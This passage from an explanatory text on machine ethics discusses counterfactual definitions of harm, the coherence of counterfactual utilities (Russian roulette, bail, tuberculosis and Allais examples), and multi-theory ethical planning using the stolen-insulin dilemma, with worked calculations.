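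### Harming and failing to benefit

Suppose instead that Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but she has not harmed him. Richens and colleagues account for this through the choice of default. Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so the default is giving nothing, and the harm is 0. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is handing over the clubs, and withholding them does a harm of 1. The default also differs between a passer-by who doesn't treat a sick patient and a doctor who fails in a duty to give drug 1. If the patient dies, the passer-by's harm is 0 and the doctor's is 0.6, the chance that the drug would have saved someone who would die untreated.

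The default therefore carries the information about duties that the measures of blame for the train crash left out. It also has a large effect on the comparison of the two drugs. These are the expected harms for every choice of default, calculated from the same model:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: drug 1 | Default: drug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Drug 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
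| Drug 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If drug 2 is the standard treatment and the designer makes it the default, switching to drug 1 causes an expected harm of 0.16, because 16 patients in every 100 would die on drug 1 but live on drug 2. The harm-averse agent then keeps prescribing drug 2, which doctors supposedly avoid.

Richens and colleagues say the default is only a point of comparison, and they don't claim it is morally best or harmless. They point out that a drug's effect is also undefined until someone says what to compare it with. A doctor who wants to know whether standard treatment hurt a patient can compare it with no treatment. This defends the definition well as a way to measure harm. But when an agent uses the measure to choose an action, someone has to pick one action as the default, and whichever action they pick gets a harm of 0.

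### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. They also replace the simple comparison with and without the action by the more permissive definition of causation from the previous section, which allows some facts to stay as they actually were. As Richens and colleagues restate the result, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

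1. The person ends up with less than the default utility.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

This handles preemption directly, without anyone having to choose a path first. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. Rebels in one camp are about to kill everyone in a neighbouring refugee camp. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees, whom the rebels would have killed anyway. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, the refugees would have lived without the bombing. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and it harmed them if the default is survival.

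Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can also blame the wrong person. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, because the second sniper would not have fired either. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, although in reality no rescue could have succeeded. This case has much the same structure as the robbery, since in each somebody else was ready to do the damage. A formula that always lets us ignore that substitute correctly blames the thief, but it also blames the officer, which is a mistake.

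The default utility explains why withholding a gift is not a harm. If Bob's default is having no clubs, he has not fallen below it. Beckers and colleagues say the default can depend on context and that people may disagree about it, which they consider an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may be using different defaults. Identifying those defaults makes the disagreement explicit but does not settle it, and a machine that has to act must still use one of them.

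In their example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, is supposed to have 10 seconds to take over, but the cars will collide in 8. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than a collision would have. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the opposite lane and back without injury. The car harmed him if the default is an uninjured driver and he is right about the swerve, but not if the default is the severe injury he would have suffered had the car done nothing. Bob therefore has reason to favour the first default, and the manufacturer the second.

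A fixed threshold can also hide a harm that somebody else repairs. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Bob has $1, Alice steals a sum from him by hacking his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, so if that is his default, Alice has not harmed him. Any default above $1 would count the theft as a harm, but it is hard to justify because Bob never had more than $1. For the harm to equal the stolen sum, the default would have to be at least $1 plus that sum, so it would depend on how much Alice decided to steal.

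Another objection is that, because the second condition refers to "some alternative", drug 1 counts as harming a patient who dies on it but would have lived on drug 2, even though drug 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. Doctors don't usually describe a drug's harms this way, though a critic of drug 1 might welcome the result. Applying the definition also requires searching through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed, which is impractical for a continuous range of doses, for example. Beckers and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging a single accident in a small model than for training a system.

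### Estimating harm from trials and behaviour

The 0.1 for drug 2 depends on the assumption that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to be robust. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. As with Ted's asbestos, survival rates give only a range. The patients harmed are those who die with the drug but would have lived without it, so their share cannot exceed the share who die with the drug or the share who would live without it:

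$$\max\{0,\;P(Y_{\bar a}=1)-P(Y_a=1)\}\;\le\;\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\min\{P(Y_{\bar a}=1),\;P(Y_a=0)\}$$

For both drugs, the range is 0 to 0.2.

When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm in place of the harm itself. A system that helps doctors choose treatments would then never exceed the permitted ratio of harm to benefit, but it can reject good treatments. Both drugs would score 0.8 − 0.2λ, so with λ above 1.5 the system would recommend no treatment. It would reject even drug 1, which in the original model saves 30 patients in every 100 and harms nobody. Extra assumptions can narrow the range. For example, if the drug never kills anyone who would have lived, the harm is 0, but the doctor usually wants to know whether that assumption is true.

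Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause. They assume that a causal model can represent how the system chooses, and that the system's predictions about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people have observed it. An observer can measure those effects, but does not know how the system's model links what happens under one decision to what would have happened under another. They conclude that the system's behaviour limits the range of its expected harm but does not determine it exactly.

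However, the limits printed in the theorem do not match the paper's own definition of harm. The theorem gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for either drug, which is impossible because only 20 per cent of treated patients die. That range is for the share of patients who would survive both with and without the drug. The correct limits, given above, support the same general conclusion. An observer who sees a medical AI prescribe drug 2 cannot tell whether its model implies that the drug kills nobody who would have lived without it, or that it kills 20 such people in every 100 patients treated. If 98 per cent of patients survived with the drug, the upper limit would fall to 0.02, and the observer would know that expected harm was low under whatever model the system used.

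Some systems that support human decisions allow a better measurement. Beckers and colleagues describe one that looks for tumours in brain scans and is more accurate than human experts overall, but misses some operable tumours. When a patient dies after such a miss, the family compares the result with what a human expert would have found, while the hospital wants to compare it only with results possible under its policy of using the system. Suppose human experts would find 80 of every 100 operable tumours and the system finds 90 (the figures are invented). The system then misses 10, and by the same limits, an expert would have found between 0 and 10 of those. A patient can take only one of the two drugs, but the system and an expert can both read the same scan, so the hospital can count these misses in a trial. If there are too many, it can have an expert check the scans that the system clears.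 It still cannot observe whether surgery would have saved the patients whose tumours both the system and the expert missed.

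## Russian roulette and bail: whether utilities over what might have been are coherent

The harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues is a counterfactual utility, a value function that depends on both the realised outcome and the outcomes that other actions would have produced. Statisticians have objected that choosing by such functions can lead to absurd or circular choices, and that the functions depend on quantities nobody can observe.

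### The deadlier gun

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) describe a player who must choose between two guns. The first kills him with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, so he should obviously pick the second. They then apply a version of "first, do no harm" that treats the first gun as the status quo. Switching to the second gun counts for 0.5 if it would save the player's life and −1 if it would kill him. They assume that the two guns' outcomes are independent.

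| With the first gun | With the second gun | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{6}{42} - 1 \times \tfrac{5}{42} = -\tfrac{1}{21}$$

so the rule tells the player to keep the deadlier gun. It would do so for any value of a saved life below 5/6.

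The rule's advice depends on the assumption that the two guns' outcomes are independent. Let k be the probability that the player would live with the first gun and die with the second. The second gun's survival rate is 1/42 higher, so the probability of the reverse must be k + 1/42, and switching is worth 0.5(k + 1/42) − k, or 1/84 − k/2. Independence makes k equal to 5/42, so the rule advises against switching. This assumption is natural for two separate spins, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also makes it in its account of counterfactuals. But suppose one wheel with 42 numbers controls both guns, and the first fires on 1 to 7 and the second on 1 to 6. Anyone who dies with the second gun would have died with the first too, so k is 0 and the rule recommends switching. The player's chances of survival with each gun are the same as before, and he has no reason to care whether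 the guns share a wheel.

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to treating "would have died with the other gun" as a fixed fact about the player, when it depends only on a random spin. They suggest averaging over the spin before applying the asymmetry. Switching raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, which is a gain, so it is worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the original calculation for a different case with the same numbers. An antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have another, unrelated condition. Five patients in every 42 would die because of the switch, since they have the second condition but not the first. This makes reluctance to switch easier to understand, but a patient who doesn't know their own genes is in the same position as the roulette player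 and would surely ask for the new antidote. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the verdict depends on what the modeller treats as fixed about a person, and regard this as a feature of the approach.

### The same numbers in a courtroom

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original calculation by applying it to bail instead of Russian roulette. A judge can release someone who is awaiting trial or impose cash bail, which may mean detention. Before trial, 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 avoid it if given cash bail. If a defendant's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime could reasonably prefer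 release. Koch and colleagues conclude that the same utility can be sensible in one setting and absurd in another.

That is true of any utility, but the example may seem convincing because bail also burdens the 30 defendants in every 42 who would not be rearrested either way, which the formula ignores by giving them a value of 0. An ordinary utility can include this burden without any counterfactuals. If avoiding a rearrest is worth 1 and imposing bail on one person is a burden of c, release is better whenever c is more than 1/42, meaning that imposing bail on 42 people is worse than one rearrest. Many judges would agree with that, whatever they think about the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

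Koch and colleagues also criticise the averaging repair. Let p and q be the chances of survival with the first and second gun. A designer who started from the table of values could extend it to probabilities with the formula 0.5(1 − p)q − p(1 − q). This formula matches the table whenever p and q are 0 or 1, but it again gives −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil specify which formula they mean, so their own answer is unambiguous. But their calculation always ranks the gun with the higher chance of survival first, so the extra weight on harm no longer affects the choice.

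### What the axioms require

To answer the charge of incoherence, Koch and colleagues turn to the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The axioms apply to preferences between lotteries, meaning assignments of probabilities to results:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes the first lottery at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
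- **Independence.** Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportions never changes which the person prefers. The mother with the coin violates this axiom.
- **Continuity.** If one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then a small enough chance of the third does not make the first worse than the second, and a small enough chance of the first does not make the third better than the second. This rules out prohibitions so strict that no gain could justify any risk of breaking them.

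People who satisfy these axioms choose as if maximising expected utility, but the underlying theorem does not specify what a result must contain. Koch and colleagues describe each result completely, including what would have happened under the other choice, as in "chose the second gun, lived, and would have died with the first". Preferences over lotteries of such results satisfy the axioms exactly when they rank the lotteries by an expected counterfactual utility.

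Adding a fifth axiom reduces these utilities to ordinary ones. It requires indifference between two lotteries that involve the same action and the same chances of each actual result, even if the lotteries differ in what would have happened otherwise. Someone can reject this axiom and still satisfy the other four, so Koch and colleagues are right that caring about what might have been is not in itself incoherent.

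However, the player who keeps the deadlier gun satisfies the four axioms, just as the judge does. As with Broome's redescription of the coin toss, describing the outcomes in more detail makes a preference consistent without making it reasonable.

The theorem also doesn't cover every departure from ordinary utility. Koch and colleagues quote Gelman and Mikhaeil as saying that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms, but the remark comes from a separate example in which each uncertain branch of a choice tree loses 10 per cent of its value. With $100 valued at 1, a 0.6 chance of $100 in a single lottery is worth 0.54. A 0.5 chance of the money, followed if it fails by a second lottery with a 0.2 chance, is worth only 0.531, although the overall chance is still 0.6. This utility depends on the shape of the tree, which a list of potential outcomes does not record.

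### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show how a rule against harm can lead a doctor round in a circle. They rank six results for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects). Latent disease ranks 4. Their three treatments are hypothetical, and each works like a die:

| Treatment | Faces of the die | Meaning |
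|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | One patient in six dies; the rest still have latent disease |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | Half develop extensively resistant disease; half are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | Five in six develop less resistant disease; one is cured without side effects |

The doctor switches to a new treatment if it would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. Suppose the results are independent. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for 7 patients in 12, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for 7 in 12. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for 25 in 36. A doctor who followed the rule through three trials would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment.

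The circle arises even without assuming independence. The trial results alone put the first two proportions between 1/2 and 2/3 and the third between 2/3 and 5/6. At the lower limits, the first two comparisons are ties, but the rule still permits both switches and transitivity still fails.

The rule goes wrong because it counts people and ignores how much each gains or loses. Moving from death to drug-resistant disease counts the same as avoiding some nausea. Ordinary utilities include the size of each gain or loss and cannot produce a circle, but someone still has to choose the numbers. If the six results are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last, but if they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

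Sawant and Stensrud cite Richens and colleagues among the sources of the definition they criticise, but the measure in that paper includes the size of each harm and benefit. If a doctor switches only when the expected benefit on this measure is greater than the expected harm, each switch raises the patients' average utility, so no series of switches can return to its starting point. Giving harm extra weight makes switching harder, but such a cycle is still impossible. The example is therefore a strong objection to counting the people harmed, but a weaker one to counterfactual utilities in general.

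Koch and colleagues reply that transitivity holds once the description of each option includes the alternative, just as the circular choices between an orange, an apple and a pear became a ranking. This preserves the axiom, but the doctor still switches from no treatment to one antibiotic, then to the other, and then back to no treatment.

They call this a menu-dependent way of projecting preferences onto actual outcomes, because the value of a treatment depends on what else the doctor can choose. They also report that if a rule for choosing between two options doesn't depend on which is listed first, it is guaranteed to avoid circular preferences, however the outcomes are related, only when its utility is the ordinary value of the actual outcome plus a term that is the same whichever option the doctor chooses. That term can never affect the choice, which limits what the approach can add.

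The alternative is to evaluate all three treatments together and give each a single number, so that the ranking can't go in a circle. Suppose the number is how many of the other two treatments a patient's result would beat, on average, again assuming independence. The scores are then 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. But when the doctor compares only strong antibiotics with no treatment, strong antibiotics are better for most patients. If a hospital runs out of weak antibiotics, the designer must decide whether to keep counting them. If they still count, the option of no treatment stays first because of a drug that nobody can take, and if they don't, strong antibiotics move ahead of it.

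### Regret and the Allais choices

People often choose as though the alternatives mattered. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known problem of this kind in 1953, and Koch and colleagues use a version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 0.2 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. If u(x) is the value of x dollars and u(0) is 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). The second requires 0.25 u(3,000) < 0.2 u(4,000), which is the same as u(3,000) < 0.8 u(4,000), so no values satisfy both. The second pair of options is the first with each probability of winning divided by four, so the choices violate independence as long as results include only money.

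Regret offers an explanation. Someone who gambles in the first experiment and loses knows that they could have had $3,000. In the second, they would probably have got nothing anyway. Koch and colleagues use a formula from regret theory in which receiving y dollars, when the other option would have paid y′, is worth

$$y + 1 - e^{-\lambda (y - y')}$$

The larger λ is, the more it hurts to miss a better prize. The formula reproduces the usual choices when λ is at least 0.003 and the two lotteries are independent. The table gives the values at λ = 0.003 for independent lotteries and for a single draw that decides both, in which, for example, tickets 1 to 20 win the $4,000 and tickets 1 to 25 win the $3,000.

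| Option | Separate draws | One draw |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 2,985 | 2,985 |
| 0.8 chance of $4,000 | 1,580 | 1,580 |
| 0.25 chance of $3,000 | −23,664 | 746 |
| 0.2 chance of $4,000 | −820 | 395 |

The formula gives the usual preference in both experiments only if people imagine a separate draw for each ticket. With a single draw, it favors the $3,000 ticket in the second experiment, because whoever wins the $4,000 would have won the $3,000 too. It also implausibly treats getting nothing when the other ticket would have paid $4,000 as a loss of about $163,000. The formula shows that regret *could* produce the Allais choices, not that it does. Even if it does, a doctor's regret is not obviously a reason to choose one treatment over another for a patient.

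### What a trial cannot measure

Even a coherent counterfactual utility may be impossible to calculate. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) discusses a disease from which 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. As with the two drugs, a trial can measure both rates but not the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of results with and without treatment would occur in the same person. The share of patients who recover only with treatment could be anywhere from 28 to 49 per cent, and the share who recover only without it anywhere from 0 to 21 per cent.

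The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl narrow such ranges by adding records of patients who chose for themselves. In one of their examples, Dawid and Senn show that the records and the trial together settle the answer for men:

| | Share of men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Do not want it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

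Treatment therefore benefits 49 per cent of men and harms 21 per cent. Dawid and Senn imagine a doctor who doesn't know what a patient wants and treats him only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. Since 49 is less than three times 21, the doctor treats nobody, and 21 per cent recover instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical, and call the whole approach "dangerously misguided".

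The table also suggests a better policy, since 70 per cent recover if doctors ask each man which treatment he wants and give it to him. Combining the data was useful because it showed that a patient's wishes predict how he will respond, and a doctor can learn those wishes without knowing any counterfactuals. The result holds only if the men in the trial and the men in the records are alike, which Dawid and Senn consider very unlikely in practice.

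Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, also warn that policies based on counterfactual utilities will in general let more people die. That is correct, but it does not refute such policies, because any aim other than saving the most lives can have the same effect. For example, a rule that lets patients refuse treatment also leads to more deaths.

Their other complaint is harder to answer. A patient can never learn whether the treatment harmed him, so no hospital can directly observe how well its policy has done. Sarvet and Stensrud add that there is no direct evidence that people have fixed responses to treatments they never receive. They think a government that bases regulations on those responses forces its citizens to accept an unverifiable metaphysics. They argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud,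 2024) that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That is reassuring for ordinary prescribing, but the roulette and bail examples are controversial because the two approaches disagree about them.

### Utilities that add up

Some counterfactual utilities avoid the problem of the unobservable joint distribution. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) find that data can determine a utility's expected value if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the result of only one option. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a designer needs only the success rate of each option, which a trial can supply. Koch and colleagues report that no other kind of utility has an identifiable expectation in every population.

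With two options and yes-or-no outcomes, there is a simple test. Add the value of switching for those it saves to its value for those it kills. The utility is additive only if the total equals the corresponding total for the two groups whom switching doesn't affect. The roulette rule fails, because 0.5 − 1 is −0.5 and the other total is 0. One could make it pass by changing the zeros:

| Effect of switching | Roulette rule | Additive version |
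|---|---|---|
| Saves the person | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Kills the person | −1 | −1 |
| None: lives either way | 0 | −0.25 |
| None: dies either way | 0 | −0.25 |

The additive version is equivalent to giving every life a value of 0.75, whether switching saves it or ends it, and subtracting 0.25 from everyone's utility for the switch. This flat penalty is why a death caused by switching still seems to count twice as heavily as a life saved. The penalty makes sense for bail, which burdens everyone who has to pay it, but not for the two guns. If the designer removes it by setting the last two rows to 0, a life saved and a life taken must count equally. Sarvet and Stensrud make a similar point about symmetric utilities, which weigh errors of commission and omission equally and so no longer express "first, do no harm" as its advocates understand it. Koch and Imai prove that, with two options, every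 additive utility ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility.

Additive utilities can do more when there are three or more options. Suppose a doctor can prescribe a drug, operate or wait, and a designer deducts 0.3 from the value of prescribing the drug whenever an operation would have cured the patient. The choice between the drug and waiting then depends partly on how well operations work, an effect no ordinary utility has. The designer needs to know only the operation's cure rate, which a trial can measure. But the deduction applies even to patients whom the drug cures. To limit it to patients who stayed ill on the drug and would have recovered after an operation, the designer would need to know how often those two results occur together in the same person, which no trial can measure.

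## Stealing insulin: planning with several moral theories and uncertain futures

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and may soon die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed this dilemma, and Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon brought it into machine ethics. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Dennis and colleagues use it to test a program that plans several steps ahead and applies more than one moral theory.

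### Two hours without insulin

The small version of the problem covers the two hours before Hal's next delivery. He has two options:

- **Wait.** Hal dies within the hour with probability 0.6. Otherwise he faces the same choice again.
- **Take Carla's insulin.** Both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

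Suppose a utilitarian counts each death as −10. Stealing is then worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Hal survives two hours of waiting with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so waiting is worth 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. The utilitarian tells him to steal. An absolute ban on stealing rules out any plan with some chance of theft, which leaves only waiting.

Kolker and colleagues object to putting everything on one scale because, if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death. So they have the people responsible for the system rank the theories instead of turning the ban into a number. Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks above the ban and waits if it ranks below. Two theories can also share a rank, either because nobody prefers one to the other or because nobody is sure which is right. The planner then needs another way to decide.

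### Defending a choice afterwards

For this it uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Before acting, one imagines the end of each possible future and checks whether the decision could still be defended from there, given what one knew when making it. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the procedure into an algorithm. They introduce it with Hansson's choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads:

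- After heads, there is nothing to criticise.
- After tails, the person has nothing and would have been better off with the apple. But they can reply that an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple.
- After taking the apple, they have passed up a good chance of something far better, and have no such reply.

Only the toss is defensible in every future, so the person should toss. In the algorithm, a future of one action "attacks" a future of another if the second future violates a principle that the first does not, and the second action was more likely to violate it. For a utilitarian, the second future must have lower utility and the second action must have had lower expected utility. The machine picks the action whose futures are least likely to be attacked.

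With a single utilitarian theory and no ties, this always selects the action with the highest expected utility. No future of that action is open to attack, because no alternative had better prospects. Every other action has at least one future worse than some future of the best action. Retrospection then provides a way to explain the choice but does not change it.

The 2023 algorithm can depart from expected utility by using utility classes. If the holiday is in a higher class than the apple, no number of apples can outweigh it, so nobody has to say how many apples a holiday is worth. But probabilities hardly matter between classes, so the algorithm would still choose the toss if the chance of heads were one in a billion. Putting a harm in the highest class has much the same effect as forbidding every act that has any chance of breaking a rule, which Hansson considers too restrictive.

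Kolker and colleagues test the algorithm on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system detects that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. Recommending it would use their data without consent, and there is a 0.05 chance that they find out. If the system recommends the book, the student reads it with probability 0.6. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so the recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54.

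| What counts | Value of recommending | Value of not recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The others finding out also counts as −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The others finding out counts as −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |
| The others finding out is in a higher class than passing | not comparable | not comparable | Don't recommend |
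| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0.54, but breaks the ban | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

The third result is very close. The algorithm also accepts probabilities in words, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "probably not" covers 20 to 40 per cent. If the student would "probably not" pass without the book, recommending the book is better only when the true probability of passing without it is below about 28 per cent.

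In the last row, every future in which the library recommends the book breaks the ban, so all of them are open to attack. If the library stays silent, only the futures in which the student fails are open to attack, and these have a probability of 0.7, so the method selects silence. It would do so even if passing the test were worth a million, because the result depends only on how likely a justified complaint is, not on how serious it is.

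The same thing happens in Hal's small problem when the two theories share a rank. The planner scores each plan for "non-acceptability", the probability of ending in a future where a theory has a justified complaint, summed over the theories. Stealing scores 1 because it always breaks the ban. Waiting scores 0.84, the probability that Hal dies, so he should wait. Even if waiting meant certain death and stealing were sure to save him without hurting Carla, the two plans would only tie. Equal rank therefore favours the ban whenever one option is sure to break it.

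### How the planner works

The larger version covers 200 minutes in steps of ten. Hal now dies with probability 0.6 at *every* step he spends without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested and having to wait. Once inside he searches for the insulin, and he can leave money for it. If he takes it, Carla dies with probability 0.1 at each later step. The planner proceeds as follows:

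1. Start from Hal's present state, with a rough estimate under each theory of how well things could turn out.
2. Add the states that his available actions could lead to.
3. Work backwards from later states to earlier ones, as in folding back, but give each option a separate score under each theory.
4. Drop any option that another one dominates, as in HERA's Pareto principle.
5. Repeat from step 2 for states that the remaining options can reach, until there are none left to add and the scores stop changing.
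6. List the possible futures of each surviving plan and find the attacks between them. Ignore an attack if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan under attack.
7. Choose the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

Kolker and colleagues ran it with separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's, then added rules about stealing.

| Theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
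| Carla's welfare first | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

When Hal comes first, the planner ignores every complaint on Carla's behalf against a plan that improves his prospects, so the zeros do not mean that nobody has a complaint. The planner would accept her certain death to raise his chance of survival by one in a million.

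Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 in the first row comes from futures in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their own rules point to Carla instead, because no other plan gives Hal better prospects. To steal the insulin, he apparently has to survive two steps and avoid arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Carla then has about a 0.85 chance of dying in the remaining 18 steps, and 0.128 × 0.85 is 0.109. (The paper labels the last run as ranking Carla below Hal. But 0.147 fits equal ranks, since it is 0.109 plus the 0.128 × 0.3 chance of a theft for which the money is not enough.)

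Adding the absolute ban raises the score by 0.128, the chance that Hal lives long enough to steal. This explains why stealing beats waiting in this version but not in the small one, where the theft was immediate. Here, Hal will probably die before he can steal. It is hard to see why a plan to steal should be more acceptable because it is likely to fail.

The verdict can also change if the planner runs again once Hal has found the insulin. Stealing now has a non-acceptability of about 1.85, with 1 for the certain theft and 0.85 for Carla's likely death. Leaving empty-handed scores about 1, because Hal will almost certainly die. The planner would therefore select leaving without the insulin, even though it originally selected going to Carla's house. Like the mother with the coin, Hal has to stick to the original plan rather than choose again.

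Machines usually have ordinary goals as well. Kolker and colleagues imagine a system that manages a company's investments and gives to charity until the company is bankrupt. To prevent this, they set a budget and discard plans whose expected cost exceeds it. In two further runs, the goal is to get the insulin, each step costs 1 and the budget is 18.5. The planner steals in both, with a non-acceptability of 0, even when one of the theories is the ban on stealing. This happens because every plan within the budget involves some chance of theft, and a plan is open to attack only if an available alternative does better. A designer who sets a goal that requires wrongdoing can therefore make the rule against it ineffective.

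### Too many futures

Retrospection requires a list of possible futures, which can become very long. A machine with three actions at each step, each of which can turn out in four ways, faces twelve branches per step. Five steps give 12⁵ = 248,832 endpoints. Twenty steps, the length of Hal's problem, would give about 4 × 10²¹ endpoints.

Hal's planner runs quickly because many branches lead to the same few situations. There are only 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took about 44 to 59 milliseconds on a laptop. But the last stages compare whole histories, and the number of histories can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend their algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

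Changing the moral theory doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* finds that hedonism is easier to compute than consequentialism or deontology, which fall in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, finds that virtue ethics has tractability problems too. A self-driving ambulance would need an answer in seconds whichever theory it used.

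One reply is that people face the same limits and make do with approximations. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe the trade-off with two quantities. Breadth, b, is the number of parties and relationships that an agent represents, and depth, H, is the number of steps it looks ahead. In their simplified model, an agent with a computing budget B must satisfy

$$\alpha b + \beta b H^p \le B$$

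where α and β are cost factors and p is at least 1. If p is 1 and the budget is large, representing twice as much roughly halves how far ahead the agent can look.

In one example, a moderator oversees a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. If the moderator plans two steps ahead, sanctioning all three looks better (−0.088 against −0.297). Over ten steps, resentment builds up and sanctioning only the extremists is better (−0.581 against −0.715), as it is in the long run. Planning with too little breadth leads to the same mistake, because a moderator who treats the three as one group cannot sanction the extremists and spare the connector.

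Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral theories as ways of saving computation. Rules remove options before the search begins, while a virtuous disposition replaces the search with a learned habit. This plausibly explains why people use rules, but it is less convincing as an account of what rules are, because the framework measures every strategy against an ideal agent that maximises total welfare over time. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong in itself does not regard the ban as a shortcut to maximising welfare. The formula for the computation required also omits the worst case, in which the number of plans to compare grows exponentially.

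Random sampling can help with that growth. From 10,000 sampled futures, a machine can usually estimate the probability of a theft to within one percentage point, however many endpoints the tree has. But about nine times out of ten, a sample of that size would not include a disaster with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Hansson advises looking first for the most probable developments that would be hardest to defend. A designer can follow this advice by searching deliberately for bad futures, if somebody has an idea of where to look.

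### Futures that nobody can know

More computing power would not help if there were no fact about what an option would lead to. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that this is the usual situation. He criticises objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, whatever anybody could have known. Suppose you helped an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. His argument runs roughly as follows:

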